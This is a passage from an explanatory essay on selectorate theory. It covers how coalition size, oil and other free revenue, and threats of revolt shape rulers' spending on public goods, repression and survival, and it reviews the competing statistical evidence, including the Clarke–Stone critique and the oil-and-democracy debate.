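Supporters also differ in how easily a ruler can replace them. A general whose troops are loyal to him personally may keep his post under any ruler, so he risks much less by defecting than the W/S formula implies and can demand more for staying.

The model also makes the strong assumption that the ruler's supporters feel completely secure. The loyalty norm depends on their having a certain place with the ruler but an uncertain one with the challenger. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) compares this version with one in which supporters are uncertain about their place with the ruler too. In that version, the ruler has to match the challenger's offer in full, so k in the equation above would fall to 1 and he would keep nothing, however few supporters he needed.

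Real rulers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, assume that a ruler learns only gradually whom he likes and trusts. New rulers replace many of the people who brought them to power. Two of Fidel Castro's 21 original ministers had gone by the end of 1959, and he replaced four more in 1960. If half of a new ruler's supporters are people he will eventually want to drop, and each year he has a 20 per cent chance of recognising any one of them, a supporter's risk of losing her place falls from 10 per cent in the first year to about 2 per cent after ten years. Early on, the ruler has to pay well because supporters doubt that they will last. As they become more secure, he can pay them less, and private goods make up a larger share of the rewards.

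Even a supporter the ruler likes may worry that the ruler will break his promises. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which a ruler depends on a few notables and is tempted to cheat them one at a time. If each notable sees only his own payment, the ruler may be able to cheat one and keep the others' support. A council or legislature where they can tell each other how he has treated them allows them to abandon him together. Some rulers are therefore safer with an institution that could bring them down, because it makes their promises believable. The basic selectorate model omits this problem by assuming that the ruler will keep rewarding his coalition.

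The model takes the sizes of the coalition and the selectorate as given. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that this is a common way to study institutions, but it leaves open why a ruler would keep to rules that limit him. The theory implies that every ruler would like to need fewer supporters. If he still needs many, something must be stopping him from changing the rules, and it could also affect policy directly. A country with wealthy, well-organised citizens might have both a large coalition and good schools because those citizens insisted on both.

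## What changes when the ruler's revenue needs no workers?

In the basic selectorate model, people outside the winning coalition have no way to affect the ruler. Alastair Smith's *The Perils of Unearned Income* (2008) adds two ways, since they produce the output that the ruler taxes and they can revolt. Using this extended model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that whether rulers respond to unrest with concessions or repression depends partly on where the government's money comes from.

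### Public goods that pay for themselves

The government's revenue in the extended model is R + Nrf(g), where R is free revenue, N is the number of residents, r is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each resident produces when the government provides g units of public goods. Public goods raise output, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, each of 10,000 residents produces √g when the ruler provides g units of public goods, and pays half of that in tax. Each unit of public goods costs 200, and free revenue is 1,000, so total revenue is 1,000 + 5,000√g. A ruler who needed no supporters and had no fear of revolt would still provide about 156 units, because they would cost him 31,250 and bring in 62,500 in tax. If all his income came from oil, he would provide none.

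### When a revolt is worth the risk

Some public goods also help people organise against the ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005) call these coordination goods. In *Development and Democracy*, which the Hoover Institution also published as *Richer but Not Freer*, they list four kinds: political rights such as free speech and peaceful assembly, wider human rights such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, a free press, and access to higher education. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of someone who would gladly join a demonstration in a neighbouring town but cannot go because they never hear about it and have no way of getting there.

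The model treats all public goods as one quantity, g, so a higher g raises output and also makes a revolt more likely to succeed. Residents revolt if the chance of success, multiplied by what they would gain from it, is greater than what they would lose by taking part. The gain is what they expect under the new regime minus the public goods they get now. In the example, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that the revolutionaries would keep their promise to set up a democracy whose leader needs the support of half the residents, though they admit that real revolutionaries often break such promises.

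Taking part costs each person 7, in the units the model uses for satisfaction. The table follows from the formulas in the example.

| Public goods | Chance of success | Gain from success | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 14% | 25 | 3.5 |
| 233 | 35% | 20 | 7 |
| 350 | 79% | 13 | 10 |
| 465 | 96% | 7 | 7 |
| 600 | 99.6% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

People with few public goods have a lot to gain but can't organise. More public goods make organising easier but eventually leave people with little to complain about, so the ruler is in danger between 233 and 465 units of public goods.

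Rulers with larger coalitions provide more public goods. A ruler with fewer than 39 supporters provides fewer than 233 units, and one with more than 662 supporters provides over 465. Between those coalition sizes, the cheapest package that keeps the coalition loyal would provoke a revolt.

### Buying people off or stopping them organising

A ruler in the danger zone can cut public goods to 233 units, which makes a revolt too unlikely to succeed, or raise them to 465, which leaves people too little to gain from one. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these responses contraction and expansion. In their example, the ruler cuts public goods if he has 494 supporters or fewer and raises them if he has more.

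The switch comes from a trade-off between public and private goods. Contracting instead of expanding saves the ruler 46,400 on public goods but loses him 31,500 in tax, a net saving of 14,900. His supporters also use public goods, though, so he has to make up their loss with private goods. With 300 supporters, he spends about 10,200 more on private goods than he would if he expanded, so he does better to contract. With 600, he spends about 17,500 more, which exceeds the saving, so he does better to expand.

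Contraction also strengthens the loyalty norm, because it shifts supporters' rewards towards private goods. Expansion weakens it.

If the ruler's revenue comes from oil, contraction saves him money on public goods and loses him no tax. Suppose the same country collects no tax and has 125,000 in oil revenue, about what a democratic government would raise in the original example. With these numbers in the model, the ruler faces a threat of revolt at coalition sizes from about 390 to 1,500, and he contracts throughout that range. With slightly more oil, he expands in a narrow band at the top of the range. Below 390 supporters, he provides so few public goods that people can't organise.

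Taxation discourages repression in this model but doesn't prevent it. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example, free revenue makes up only about 1 per cent of the total, yet the ruler still chooses repression across nearly three-quarters of the range in which revolt is a threat.

### Clinics without newspapers

A ruler can close newspapers and keep the roads open, but the argument about lost output depends on treating all public goods as one. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs argue that governments in China, Russia and Vietnam learned to suppress coordination goods, which help opponents organize, while still providing other public goods. They say earlier autocracies often suppressed both and damaged their economies. China, for example, set up an internet police unit and made Microsoft block words such as "freedom" in software for bloggers, while its economy kept growing. In Bueno de Mesquita and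 Downs's study of about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999, countries could suppress coordination goods and still grow substantially, except at the highest incomes.

If that is right, even a ruler who depends on taxes can restrict the press and public meetings without losing much revenue. His need for taxpayers gives him a good reason to provide clinics and primary schools, but a weaker reason to allow political freedom.

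Oil-funded rulers don't always neglect clinics and schools. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head and had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to whether the ruler faced an organised movement trying to take over the central government. A ruler with oil can pay for soldiers and still afford welfare to draw people away from such a movement. Across countries, they find that secondary-school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher in oil states that had faced this threat than in those that had not.

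This counts against a simple prediction that oil-funded rulers respond to threats by cutting public goods. It fits more easily with a narrower prediction that they restrict coordination goods, since Eibl and Hertog also expect rulers to prefer handing out welfare over sharing power. A ruler can build hospitals to calm the public and still ban opposition newspapers.

Automation can make repression more attractive to a state, according to the model in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026). The state in the model acts for the owners of capital. As machines take over workers' tasks, the workers' share of income falls and they have more reason to revolt. The state can respond by taxing income to pay for a public good, but it must provide more of that good as firms automate more tasks. Repression costs a fixed share of output, so it becomes the cheaper response as automation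 advances, unless the threat of revolt is weak.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect a strong threat to produce repression, while Eibl and Hertog find that it produced welfare in oil states. The ruler's choice depends largely on the cost of repression. If soldiers demand higher pay as the public grows angrier, or might refuse to shoot, that cost isn't fixed and welfare becomes more attractive to the ruler. The automation model is also purely theoretical, whereas Eibl and Hertog test their claim on real countries.

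### Oil gives people more to fight over

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the ruler chooses contraction because he still has to worry that the public could overthrow him, and free revenue makes people more willing to try. A ruler with a small coalition spends little of the oil money on public goods, while a democratic government would spend most of it on them. Each extra barrel therefore adds more to what ordinary people could gain from a revolution than to what they receive now.

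In the numerical example, a ruler with 30 supporters is safe from revolt when free revenue is 1,000. If free revenue rises to 10,000 and taxes stay the same, he is in danger, and the range in which rulers are threatened widens to roughly 18 to 800 supporters.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that, in their simulations, extra free revenue typically makes rulers with larger coalitions contract too. Here, the switch to expansion instead comes slightly earlier, at about 465 supporters rather than 494. Oil that comes on top of taxes leaves the ruler with as much tax revenue to lose as before. The case for repression is much stronger when oil replaces taxes.

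Cabrales and Hauk, in *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources*, reach a similar conclusion about revolt with a different model. In their model, citizens vote, but after the election they can also stage a revolution, seize the resource and divide the income equally. New discoveries can provoke revolution in countries with weak institutions. Where the government has to worry about revolution, education falls as resource wealth rises, because educated citizens would manage the seized oil better and so have more to gain from revolting.

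### Why purges come as a surprise

A ruler who has survived the threat of revolt would still like to need fewer supporters. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example, members of a coalition smaller than 377 would gain from a purge if they survived it. But each member must also weigh the chance of being purged.

Suppose the ruler wants to cut his coalition from 300 to 150 and there is no threat of revolt. By the formulas in the example, members who stay gain 0.6 units of satisfaction a year and those he drops lose 6.5, so someone with an even chance of staying should oppose the purge. Members who know they are the ruler's least favourite supporters have even more reason to oppose it, and in the model a single defection to a challenger brings him down. The ruler wants all his supporters to believe they are favourites, but they have little reason to believe him, since he would say the same to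 someone he was about to drop.

The ruler's best chance is to finish the purge before anyone can react. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith illustrate this with Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979 after his predecessor retired, supposedly because of ill health. Six days later, he called the government's leading figures to the ruling Baath party's headquarters and had the meeting filmed. He announced that he had discovered a plot against him, which most people now believe he invented, and read out the names of 68 alleged plotters one at a time. Each had to leave the room. As the others realised what was happening, those he named became more reluctant to go, and armed guards escorted them out. The men still seated began to cheer once they understood that they had survived. The regime later executed 22 of those named, and Saddam had copies of the film distributed widely in Iraq.

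The audience had no chance to weigh the odds together or find a challenger to join. The case illustrates the logic well, but it can't show how often such purges succeed. Saddam also still depended on guards who would march senior officials out of the room.

A threat of revolt makes a purge somewhat easier. If the ruler has already cut public goods to 233 units, supporters rely more on private goods, so those who survive a purge gain more from sharing them with fewer people. In the example where the coalition shrinks from 300 to 150 members, each survivor gains about 1.5 units instead of 0.6. A purged member still loses nearly 7, so the coalition should resist, though a little less strongly. People outside the coalition get 233 units either way, so they have no reason to interfere.

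### The coalition still has to agree

Free revenue changes what the ruler must offer the public, but it doesn't by itself reduce W, the number of supporters he needs. A king who discovers oil can stop worrying about a tax strike by farmers, but if he needed the support of a dozen generals before, he still does. It isn't clear that free revenue makes those supporters cheaper, either. When all revenue is free and nobody can revolt, the ruler has to spend a fixed share of it to stay in office. If oil income doubles, a challenger can offer twice as much, so the ruler has to double what he spends on staying in power.

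How the ruler handles unrest can later change the size of his coalition. After expanding public goods, he has to satisfy both a public that wants them and a small coalition that wants private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that he may then accept a larger coalition, because its members also want public goods and the same spending can please both groups. After cutting public goods, he has more reason to shrink the coalition and meets less resistance. Their statistical results fit this pattern, with oil linked to more autocratic institutions mainly where coalitions are small and unrest is growing.

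*Oil income and the personalization of autocratic politics* (Fails 2020) also finds that increases in oil income are followed by more personal rule within autocracies. One explanation is that oil money pays for patronage and lets a leader avoid building institutions that might restrain him. He still has to remove colleagues who obstruct him and keep paying those who help him do it.

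## Do the data support selectorate theory?

Selectorate theory predicts that rulers who need more supporters will rely more on public goods and less on private ones. This is hard to test because nobody can count the supporters a real ruler needs. Even a king may not know how many of his cousins would have to turn against him before he fell. Researchers therefore infer the size of the winning coalition from a country's institutions, and much of the dispute over the evidence is about whether they have measured coalition size or just democracy.

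### Four yes-or-no questions

The standard index, from *The Logic of Political Survival*, scores each country in each year on four questions, with one point for each yes. Is the regime civilian? Did the ruler gain office by some route other than inheritance or a rigged, unopposed election? Is the top office open to people outside a closed group? Is there a competitive party system? Dividing the total by four gives W a value of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The first answer comes from a historical data archive compiled by Arthur Banks, and the other three come from Polity, a dataset that political scientists often use to rate how democratic a country is.

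A military junta would typically score 0 and a civilian hereditary monarchy 0.25. A one-party state run by civilians could score 0.5 if anyone can in principle rise to the top. The score doesn't depend on how many people the ruler needs, so a king who needs three brothers gets the same score as one who needs two hundred princes.

The measure of the selectorate is even cruder. It is 0 if a country has no legislature, 0.5 if it has an unelected one and 1 if it has an elected one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues called their measures "crude and primitive" but thought them good enough to show the general pattern. Gallagher and Hanson's doubt about applying the theory to autocracies with weak formal institutions is also relevant to the index, which is based mostly on formal institutions.

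It is reasonable to assume that a ruler who faces open competition needs more supporters than one who doesn't. But Polity uses the same three components in its democracy score, so the two measures rise and fall together. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, put their correlation at 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between W and W/S, so in practice researchers can't use these data to separate the effect of a small coalition from the effect of having little chance of joining the next one.

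### Coalition size or democracy?

Clarke and Stone showed that the original tests in *The Logic of Political Survival* did not properly control for democracy and income. Those tests had appeared to support the theory strongly. For example, people in countries with the largest coalitions appeared to live nearly 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest, with democracy and income supposedly held constant.

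Countries with large coalitions tend to be democratic and rich. A standard regression separates the effects of these traits by using the cases where they diverge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead controlled only for the parts of democracy and income that W and S did not predict. This attributed to W any effect it shared with democracy and income. Clarke and Stone proved that the resulting estimate for W has the same bias as one from an analysis that omits democracy.

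Their example of national savings shows how large the error can be. The original estimate was that moving from the smallest to the largest coalition raised savings by 12.6 points. But countries with the largest coalitions are also richer, by 3.69 on a logarithmic income scale, and each unit on that scale goes with 6.24 points more savings. Income therefore accounts for 3.69 × 6.24, or about 23 points. Democracy offsets about 8 of those, leaving about 15.2. The corrected estimate for W is 12.6 − 15.2, or −2.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

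Clarke and Stone repeated the book's main tests with the actual democracy and income variables. Of 70 estimates, 28 lost statistical significance and another five became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size (W) in 64 of the 70. The table shows how the estimates for W changed for some of the outcomes.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of W after the correction |
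|---|---|
| Trade, investment, number of doctors | At least as large as before, and significant |
| Girls' secondary schooling, low birth weight | Smaller, but significant |
| Education spending, death rate | At least halved, but significant |
| Life expectancy, infant mortality | At least three-quarters smaller, but significant |
| Black markets, construction | Smaller and not significant |
| Corruption, health spending | At least three-quarters smaller and not significant |
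| Civil liberties, years of education | At least 95 per cent smaller and not significant |
| Economic growth | Opposite direction, not significant |
| Government spending, social security | Opposite direction, significant |

The effect on life expectancy falls from 13.5 years to less than 3.5. The results for private goods are worse for the theory. The book measured private goods through black markets, construction and corruption, and none of the three is significantly related to W once the analysis properly controls for democracy and income.

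Clarke and Stone also tried a different measure of W/S, based on work by the political scientist G. Bingham Powell. Only two results, for income and trade openness, supported the theory, while ten contradicted it and 17 were not significant. But Powell's work deals with elections in democracies, so this check is of little use for comparing democracies with juntas.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled only for elements of democracy not already included in W. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and it explained more of the variation than the remaining elements of democracy did for 25 of the 31. Only three outcomes failed the test of significance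 and direction, so most of those in the lower half of the table presumably passed it.

The two sides reached such different results largely because they asked different questions. Clarke and Stone controlled for the whole democracy score, which contains three of the four ingredients of W. The remaining variation in W mainly reflects whether the regime is military and how much weight each ingredient gets. Morrow and colleagues attributed the effects of the shared ingredients to W, so if competitive elections improve public health for any reason, their analysis counts the improvement as an effect of W.

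Which control is better depends on what causes what. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues told Clarke and Stone that they see democracy as partly a result of coalition size. Suppose a ruler who needs many supporters has to tolerate a free press, and journalists then expose bad hospitals. Controlling for press freedom would hide part of the coalition's effect. But if that is the reason for leaving democracy out, the results can't also show that coalition size matters more than democracy, which was one of the book's main claims.

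After this exchange, there is still good evidence that civilian regimes with open competition for office do better on measures of health, schooling and trade. There is much weaker evidence that they do better because their rulers need more supporters. Competitive elections also bring public criticism, independent courts and a peaceful way to remove incompetent leaders, and the index doesn't separate these from coalition size.

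### Public goods, club goods and a laboratory test

Even a clear relationship between W and public goods might not be a good test of the theory. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that its core assumptions don't clearly imply that rulers with large coalitions will rely on public goods. The prediction depends on modelling choices those assumptions don't justify. Such rulers may be more likely to provide club goods, which benefit everyone in one group and exclude everyone else. A government that depends on farmers' votes, for example, could subsidise every farm in the country and do nothing about air pollution in the cities.

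Coalition size still matters under this objection, and Arena and Nicoletti want to keep that part of the theory. But people outside a large coalition may not benefit from its size, because a ruler who can reward half the population as a group may leave the other half with very little.

A laboratory experiment can separate coalition size from other features of democracy, because the experimenter sets the number of supporters a leader needs. Andrew Bausch did this in *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory* (2014), and his results broadly supported the prediction that leaders who need more supporters provide more public goods. This is evidence that the model's incentives can affect real people, but it is weaker evidence about governments, since participants who lose a laboratory game don't risk prison or exile.

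### Oil, aid and the freedom to organise

The tests of free revenue are more relevant to rulers who no longer need taxpayers. In a 2008 paper on institutional change, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested their prediction that oil and aid lead rulers with small coalitions to cut coordination goods when the threat of revolution grows. They expected no effect without such a threat.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built an index of these goods from a rating of civil liberties, the number of radios per person, the number of general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They measured the threat by comparing the level of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions with the level five years earlier. General strikes therefore count as a sign of both freedom and danger to the ruler. This overlap probably doesn't explain the findings, because they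 got similar results using the civil liberties rating alone.

The main test covers 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. In countries with the smallest coalitions and rising unrest, oil or aid worth 10 per cent of national income (GDP) was associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation within five years. A standard deviation is roughly how far a country typically lies from the average, so this is a modest but noticeable change. Countries with the largest coalitions showed no such fall.

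The data fit the prediction about calmer times less well. Where unrest was falling, oil was still associated with a significant loss of these public goods in small coalitions, and the estimated loss was slightly larger than where unrest was rising. Aid had no clear effect in those cases, and oil and aid together were not significant. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe the effects without rising unrest as muted, which is fair for oil and aid combined but not for oil alone. Perhaps rulers with oil suppress opposition before it becomes visible. Falling unrest would then not reliably show that they feel safe, but this explanation makes the theory harder to test.

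Health measures did not depend as strongly on oil and aid. This fits the argument that rulers can restrict newspapers while keeping clinics open.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also looked at whether rulers with free revenue later shrank their coalitions, using data on 134 countries from 1962 to 1999. Where coalitions were small and unrest was rising, having oil exports worth 10 per cent of GDP was associated with a fall in W of about 0.02 over five years. One step on the index is 0.25, so this is equivalent to about one country in twelve dropping a single step. They write that larger coalitions reduce the effect, but the estimated reduction is small and not statistically significant when they measure institutions by W. It is clearer when they use Polity's democracy score.

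The results for aid differed from those for oil. Where unrest was rising and W was already above about 0.3, more aid was associated with growing coalitions. This might be partly because donors can attach conditions to aid or stop paying it.

None of these tests uses the flawed method that Clarke and Stone criticised. Their results are also broadly similar whether Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use W or the Polity score. That makes the link between oil and lost freedoms more believable, but it doesn't show that coalition size is what makes some countries vulnerable to that loss.

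### How long rulers stay in power

The theory also predicts that a ruler with a small coalition is vulnerable at first and then becomes very secure, as supporters learn whom he intends to keep. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found this pattern in their 2010 paper on leader survival. Between one month and five years in office, the risk of removal fell by more than five-sixths for leaders with the smallest coalitions, but by only 4 per cent for those with the largest. The theory is a plausible explanation for this difference, but so are the regular elections and term limits that keep democratic leaders at risk throughout their careers.

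Leaders in countries that score highest on selectorate size also lasted longer, as the loyalty norm implies. Taken at face value, the estimate puts their risk of removal about 60 per cent below that of leaders in the lowest-scoring countries. But these scores are based only on whether a country has a legislature and whether voters elect it. A legislature might protect a ruler for other reasons, for example by making his promises to powerful supporters more believable, as in Myerson's model.

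Free revenue appeared to help leaders with small coalitions stay in power. For them, non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP was associated with roughly half the risk of removal. The same amount of oil exports was associated with a risk about 20 per cent lower, although that estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither had a clear effect on the risk for leaders with large coalitions.

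When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith included oil and aid in the same model, neither was significant. The smaller sample could be partly responsible, because missing aid figures reduced the number of observations from 4,086 to 3,003. Even so, the result for oil is less secure than the result for non-tax revenue. The correlation between the two measures is only 0.12, so evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

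In the same paper, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked again at whether free revenue leads rulers to shrink their coalitions, using changes over three years. In their initial analysis, oil was associated with smaller coalitions, especially where unrest was growing. When they compared each country only with itself over time, the general effect of oil disappeared, which suggests that it came from lasting differences between oil producers and other countries. But the combination of oil and growing unrest was still associated with shrinking coalitions, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

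The results for non-tax revenue are almost the opposite. It was associated with smaller coalitions in general, but the association was no stronger when unrest was growing. A supporter of the theory could cite the oil result and a critic could cite this one, and the paper gives no strong reason to prefer either.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also tested the claim that a free press helps people organise. They compared its effect with that of earthquakes, which rulers can't foresee and which bring many displaced people together. In countries with the smallest coalitions, a serious earthquake raised unrest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A one-step improvement in press freedom, such as from "not free" to "partially free", raised it by slightly more. Neither had this effect in countries with large coalitions. Rulers' own choices can't easily explain the earthquake result, but the press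 result is less certain because the protest counts come from news reports, and a freer press may simply report more protests.

### Better measures of the coalition

Later researchers have tried to replace the five-step index. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) uses data from V-Dem, a project that asks experts on each country to rate its institutions. The new W averages four scores: the independence of the body that runs elections, the independence of opposition parties, the barriers to forming or running a party, and whether succession stays within a family, the military or a single party. It takes thousands of values instead of five.

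In tests on 30 measures of government policy, the new index generally did better than eight standard indicators of regime type. This held among all countries, among democracies alone and among autocracies alone. The result for autocracies supports the theory most, because it means the index does more than separate democracies from dictatorships.

The measure still doesn't count supporters. Three of its four scores concern elections and parties, so an autocracy can improve its rating by easing restrictions on opposition parties, even if the ruler depends on the same generals. A better prediction of policy may therefore show that competition matters within autocracies without showing that rulers there need more supporters.

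In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) estimate each ruler's risk of facing a revolution or a coup from his health, his time in office, the economy and existing institutions. They then use the new index to test whether these risks predict later changes in W. Rulers tended to enlarge the coalition when the public was the greater threat and to shrink it when their own supporters were. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did.

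This finding supports the idea that rulers change institutions before a threat becomes reality. However, the risk estimates depend partly on a country's existing institutions, which may affect later change in other ways. The finding also complicates the earlier account of free revenue, in which a threat from the public could lead a ruler with oil to shrink his coalition.

The most direct measure comes from a different group of researchers. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises work published in 2025 that covers 1789 to 2020. Experts identified the social groups whose withdrawal of support would substantially increase the chance of a regime losing power. This is much closer to the idea of an essential supporter than a question about party competition is.

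Regimes with larger coalitions lasted longer, both overall and among autocracies. Regimes with more varied supporters also lasted longer. An otherwise average regime that relied on one social group had about a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4 per cent for a regime that relied on ten or more groups. A larger coalition was associated with a lower risk of collapse through a popular uprising, but not through a coup by the military or by the ruler himself.

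Selectorate theory predicts that small coalitions keep individual rulers in office, while these results are about regimes, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Britain, for example, has replaced dozens of prime ministers without changing its system of government. The finding for autocracies is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it suggests that a ruler who narrows his coalition to gain control over revenue may weaken the regime he depends on. Secure regimes may also attract more supporters, which would make coalition size partly a result of stability.

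### Coalitions of a few people

These data are least informative about the smallest coalitions. In the basic model, public goods almost disappear when a ruler needs ten supporters instead of a thousand, but neither version of W would reflect the smaller coalition if the country's rules for choosing a leader and forming parties stayed the same.

The newer data on support groups don't solve this problem. Kiflemariam and Knutsen explain that the definition of a support group includes wider groups that rulers rely on or represent, as well as narrow elites, even if those wider groups have no direct part in making policy. An expert might list the army as one group, for example, without saying whether the ruler needs most of its officers or only three generals.

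None of these indices measures how secure supporters feel either, though this strongly affects the ruler's share of revenue in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*. In a group of five, that feeling could depend on old friendships, family ties or a single broken promise.

Predictions about rulers who need only a handful of supporters rest mainly on the model and on individual cases. Laboratory experiments can use groups this small, and historians can describe individual juntas and royal courts, but neither systematically compares governments that depended on five, fifty and five hundred people.

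## Does oil money keep autocrats in power?

Oil-funded states are the best available evidence on rulers who hardly need taxpayers, because researchers can estimate how much oil a country produces and what it is worth, while nobody can count the supporters a ruler needs. Scholars still disagree about how oil affects politics, partly because they use "resource curse" for several different claims.

The best-known claim is that oil stops autocracies from becoming democracies. Another is that oil protects a regime, such as a royal family or a ruling party, against any rival, including would-be autocrats. Oil might also keep an individual ruler in office longer, or lead governments to provide worse public services.

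In Mexico, oil may have prolonged a regime without prolonging any president's time in office. One party governed the country for most of the twentieth century, but each president served a single six-year term. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, cites research suggesting that the oil boom of the 1970s helped sustain one-party rule. Mexico still became a democracy at the end of the century.

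### Comparing countries

Most early research on oil and autocracy consisted of case studies of the Middle East. These studies could show how rulers used oil money, but not whether oil made the region autocratic, because nearly all its governments had been authoritarian since independence. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after he accounted for other explanations such as the influence of Islam. The pattern also held outside the Middle East.

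Exporters of other minerals were more authoritarian too, but exporters of other commodities were not. This fits the idea of free revenue, because a copper mine employs few people and the state can easily capture its profits, while the income from cocoa goes to thousands of farmers.

Ross tested three explanations for the pattern and found at least limited support for each. The rentier effect is that governments with oil keep taxes low and spend heavily on patronage, so people demand less of a say. The repression effect is that these governments can afford larger security forces. The modernisation effect is that oil makes a country richer without the social and cultural changes that usually help to produce democracy. Ross also quotes a challenge to the tax argument from John Waterbury, a scholar of the Middle East, who found that heavy taxes there had provoked revolts but little pressure for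 democracy.

Ross measured oil reliance by dividing a country's fuel exports by its GDP, which can be misleading. Suppose two countries each export oil worth $10 billion. One has an economy of $200 billion, so its oil reliance is 5 per cent. Corrupt rulers have reduced the other's economy to $20 billion, so its reliance is 50 per cent. Comparing the two would link oil reliance to bad government even if oil had done no harm. Many later studies use oil income per person, which avoids this problem.

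Countries also differ in many ways that are hard to measure, and no list of control variables is likely to capture all of them. Saudi Arabia and Sweden, for example, had different political histories long before anyone found oil in Saudi Arabia.

### Following the same country over time

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) accounted for lasting differences between countries by comparing each country only with itself, using data going back to 1800. If oil causes autocracy, Venezuela, for example, should have become less democratic as its oil income grew. They looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals and found that pattern in only eight. In 19, democracy and resource income rose and fell together, and the other 26 showed no clear relationship. In their statistical tests, they also found no evidence that resource income makes countries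 less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that comparing a country only with its own past is not enough. Suppose an oil producer's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 as its oil income grows, while a similar country without oil goes from 20 to 50. The oil producer's scores alone suggest that oil does no harm, but comparing the two countries suggests that oil held democracy back by 20 points. The real data look somewhat like this. Oil-reliant countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved further and faster.

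Haber and Menaldo partly addressed this problem in the last part of their study, where they compared resource producers with neighbours that did not rely on resources. Andersen and Ross repeated that comparison but allowed the effect of oil to change after 1980. In all four of their tests, the effect became less favourable to democracy, and the change was statistically significant in three. This suggests that the effect of oil changed, but it doesn't prove that oil held democracy back overall after 1980.

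Following a country over time can also hide a constant effect. If oil has kept a monarchy in power for as long as the data go back, its democracy score stays low throughout, and researchers using this method count the low score as a permanent feature of the country. Short-term changes in oil income are not very informative either, because many governments save when prices are high and borrow when they are low. Andersen and Ross think it makes more sense to look for effects over several years than from year to year.

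### When governments took control of the oil

Most of the two centuries in Haber and Menaldo's data cover a period when no autocrat could have relied on oil revenue. No country produced oil worth $100 per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Even then, a few large foreign companies kept most of the rent. This changed in the 1970s, when governments renegotiated contracts or nationalised the industry. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

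They found that the political effects of oil changed too. The table shows the yearly chance of a transition to democracy for countries with different amounts of oil income per person.

| Period | Up to $100 | More than $100 | More than $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

If the later rates held for 20 years, an autocracy with little or no oil would have a 53 per cent chance of becoming a democracy. The chance would be 27 per cent for one with more than $100 of oil income per person, and 14 per cent for one with more than $500.

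The rate for oil producers as a whole hardly fell after 1980. The gap opened mainly because the rate for other countries more than doubled, as democracy spread through Latin America, eastern Europe and parts of Africa and Asia. Oil seems to have helped autocrats resist the democratization that removed others from power.

Andersen and Ross reach a similar result with methods much like Haber and Menaldo's, which compare each country with itself over time and account for worldwide changes from year to year. The two sides therefore disagree less about method than about whether the effect of oil stayed the same for two centuries. A constant effect seems unlikely, given how little oil money reached governments before the 1970s.

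It is less clear that nationalisation caused the change. Oil prices also jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79, so governments gained control of the industry just as it became much more valuable. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove their explanation without better data on nationalisation. Other events, such as the collapse of Soviet power, may also have affected oil producers and their neighbours differently. Their analysis allows for the spread of democracy within each region, which deals with some of this problem but probably not all.

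The estimated effect is also fairly small and depends on when the change is dated. If it is dated to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person is associated with a fall of 1 point in a 100-point democracy score over five years. If it is dated to 1984, the fall is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross consider these effects large, but they estimate that oil accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores among consistent oil producers after 1984. They think the true effect is larger because their analysis includes democracies, where they expect oil to have little effect.

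### Politics also affects how much oil a country produces

How much oil a country produces depends on geology, but also on exploration, investment in wells and decisions about how fast to pump. Andersen and Ross point out that rich democracies invest much more in extraction than other countries. Oil could therefore appear to promote democracy only because democracy increases oil production.

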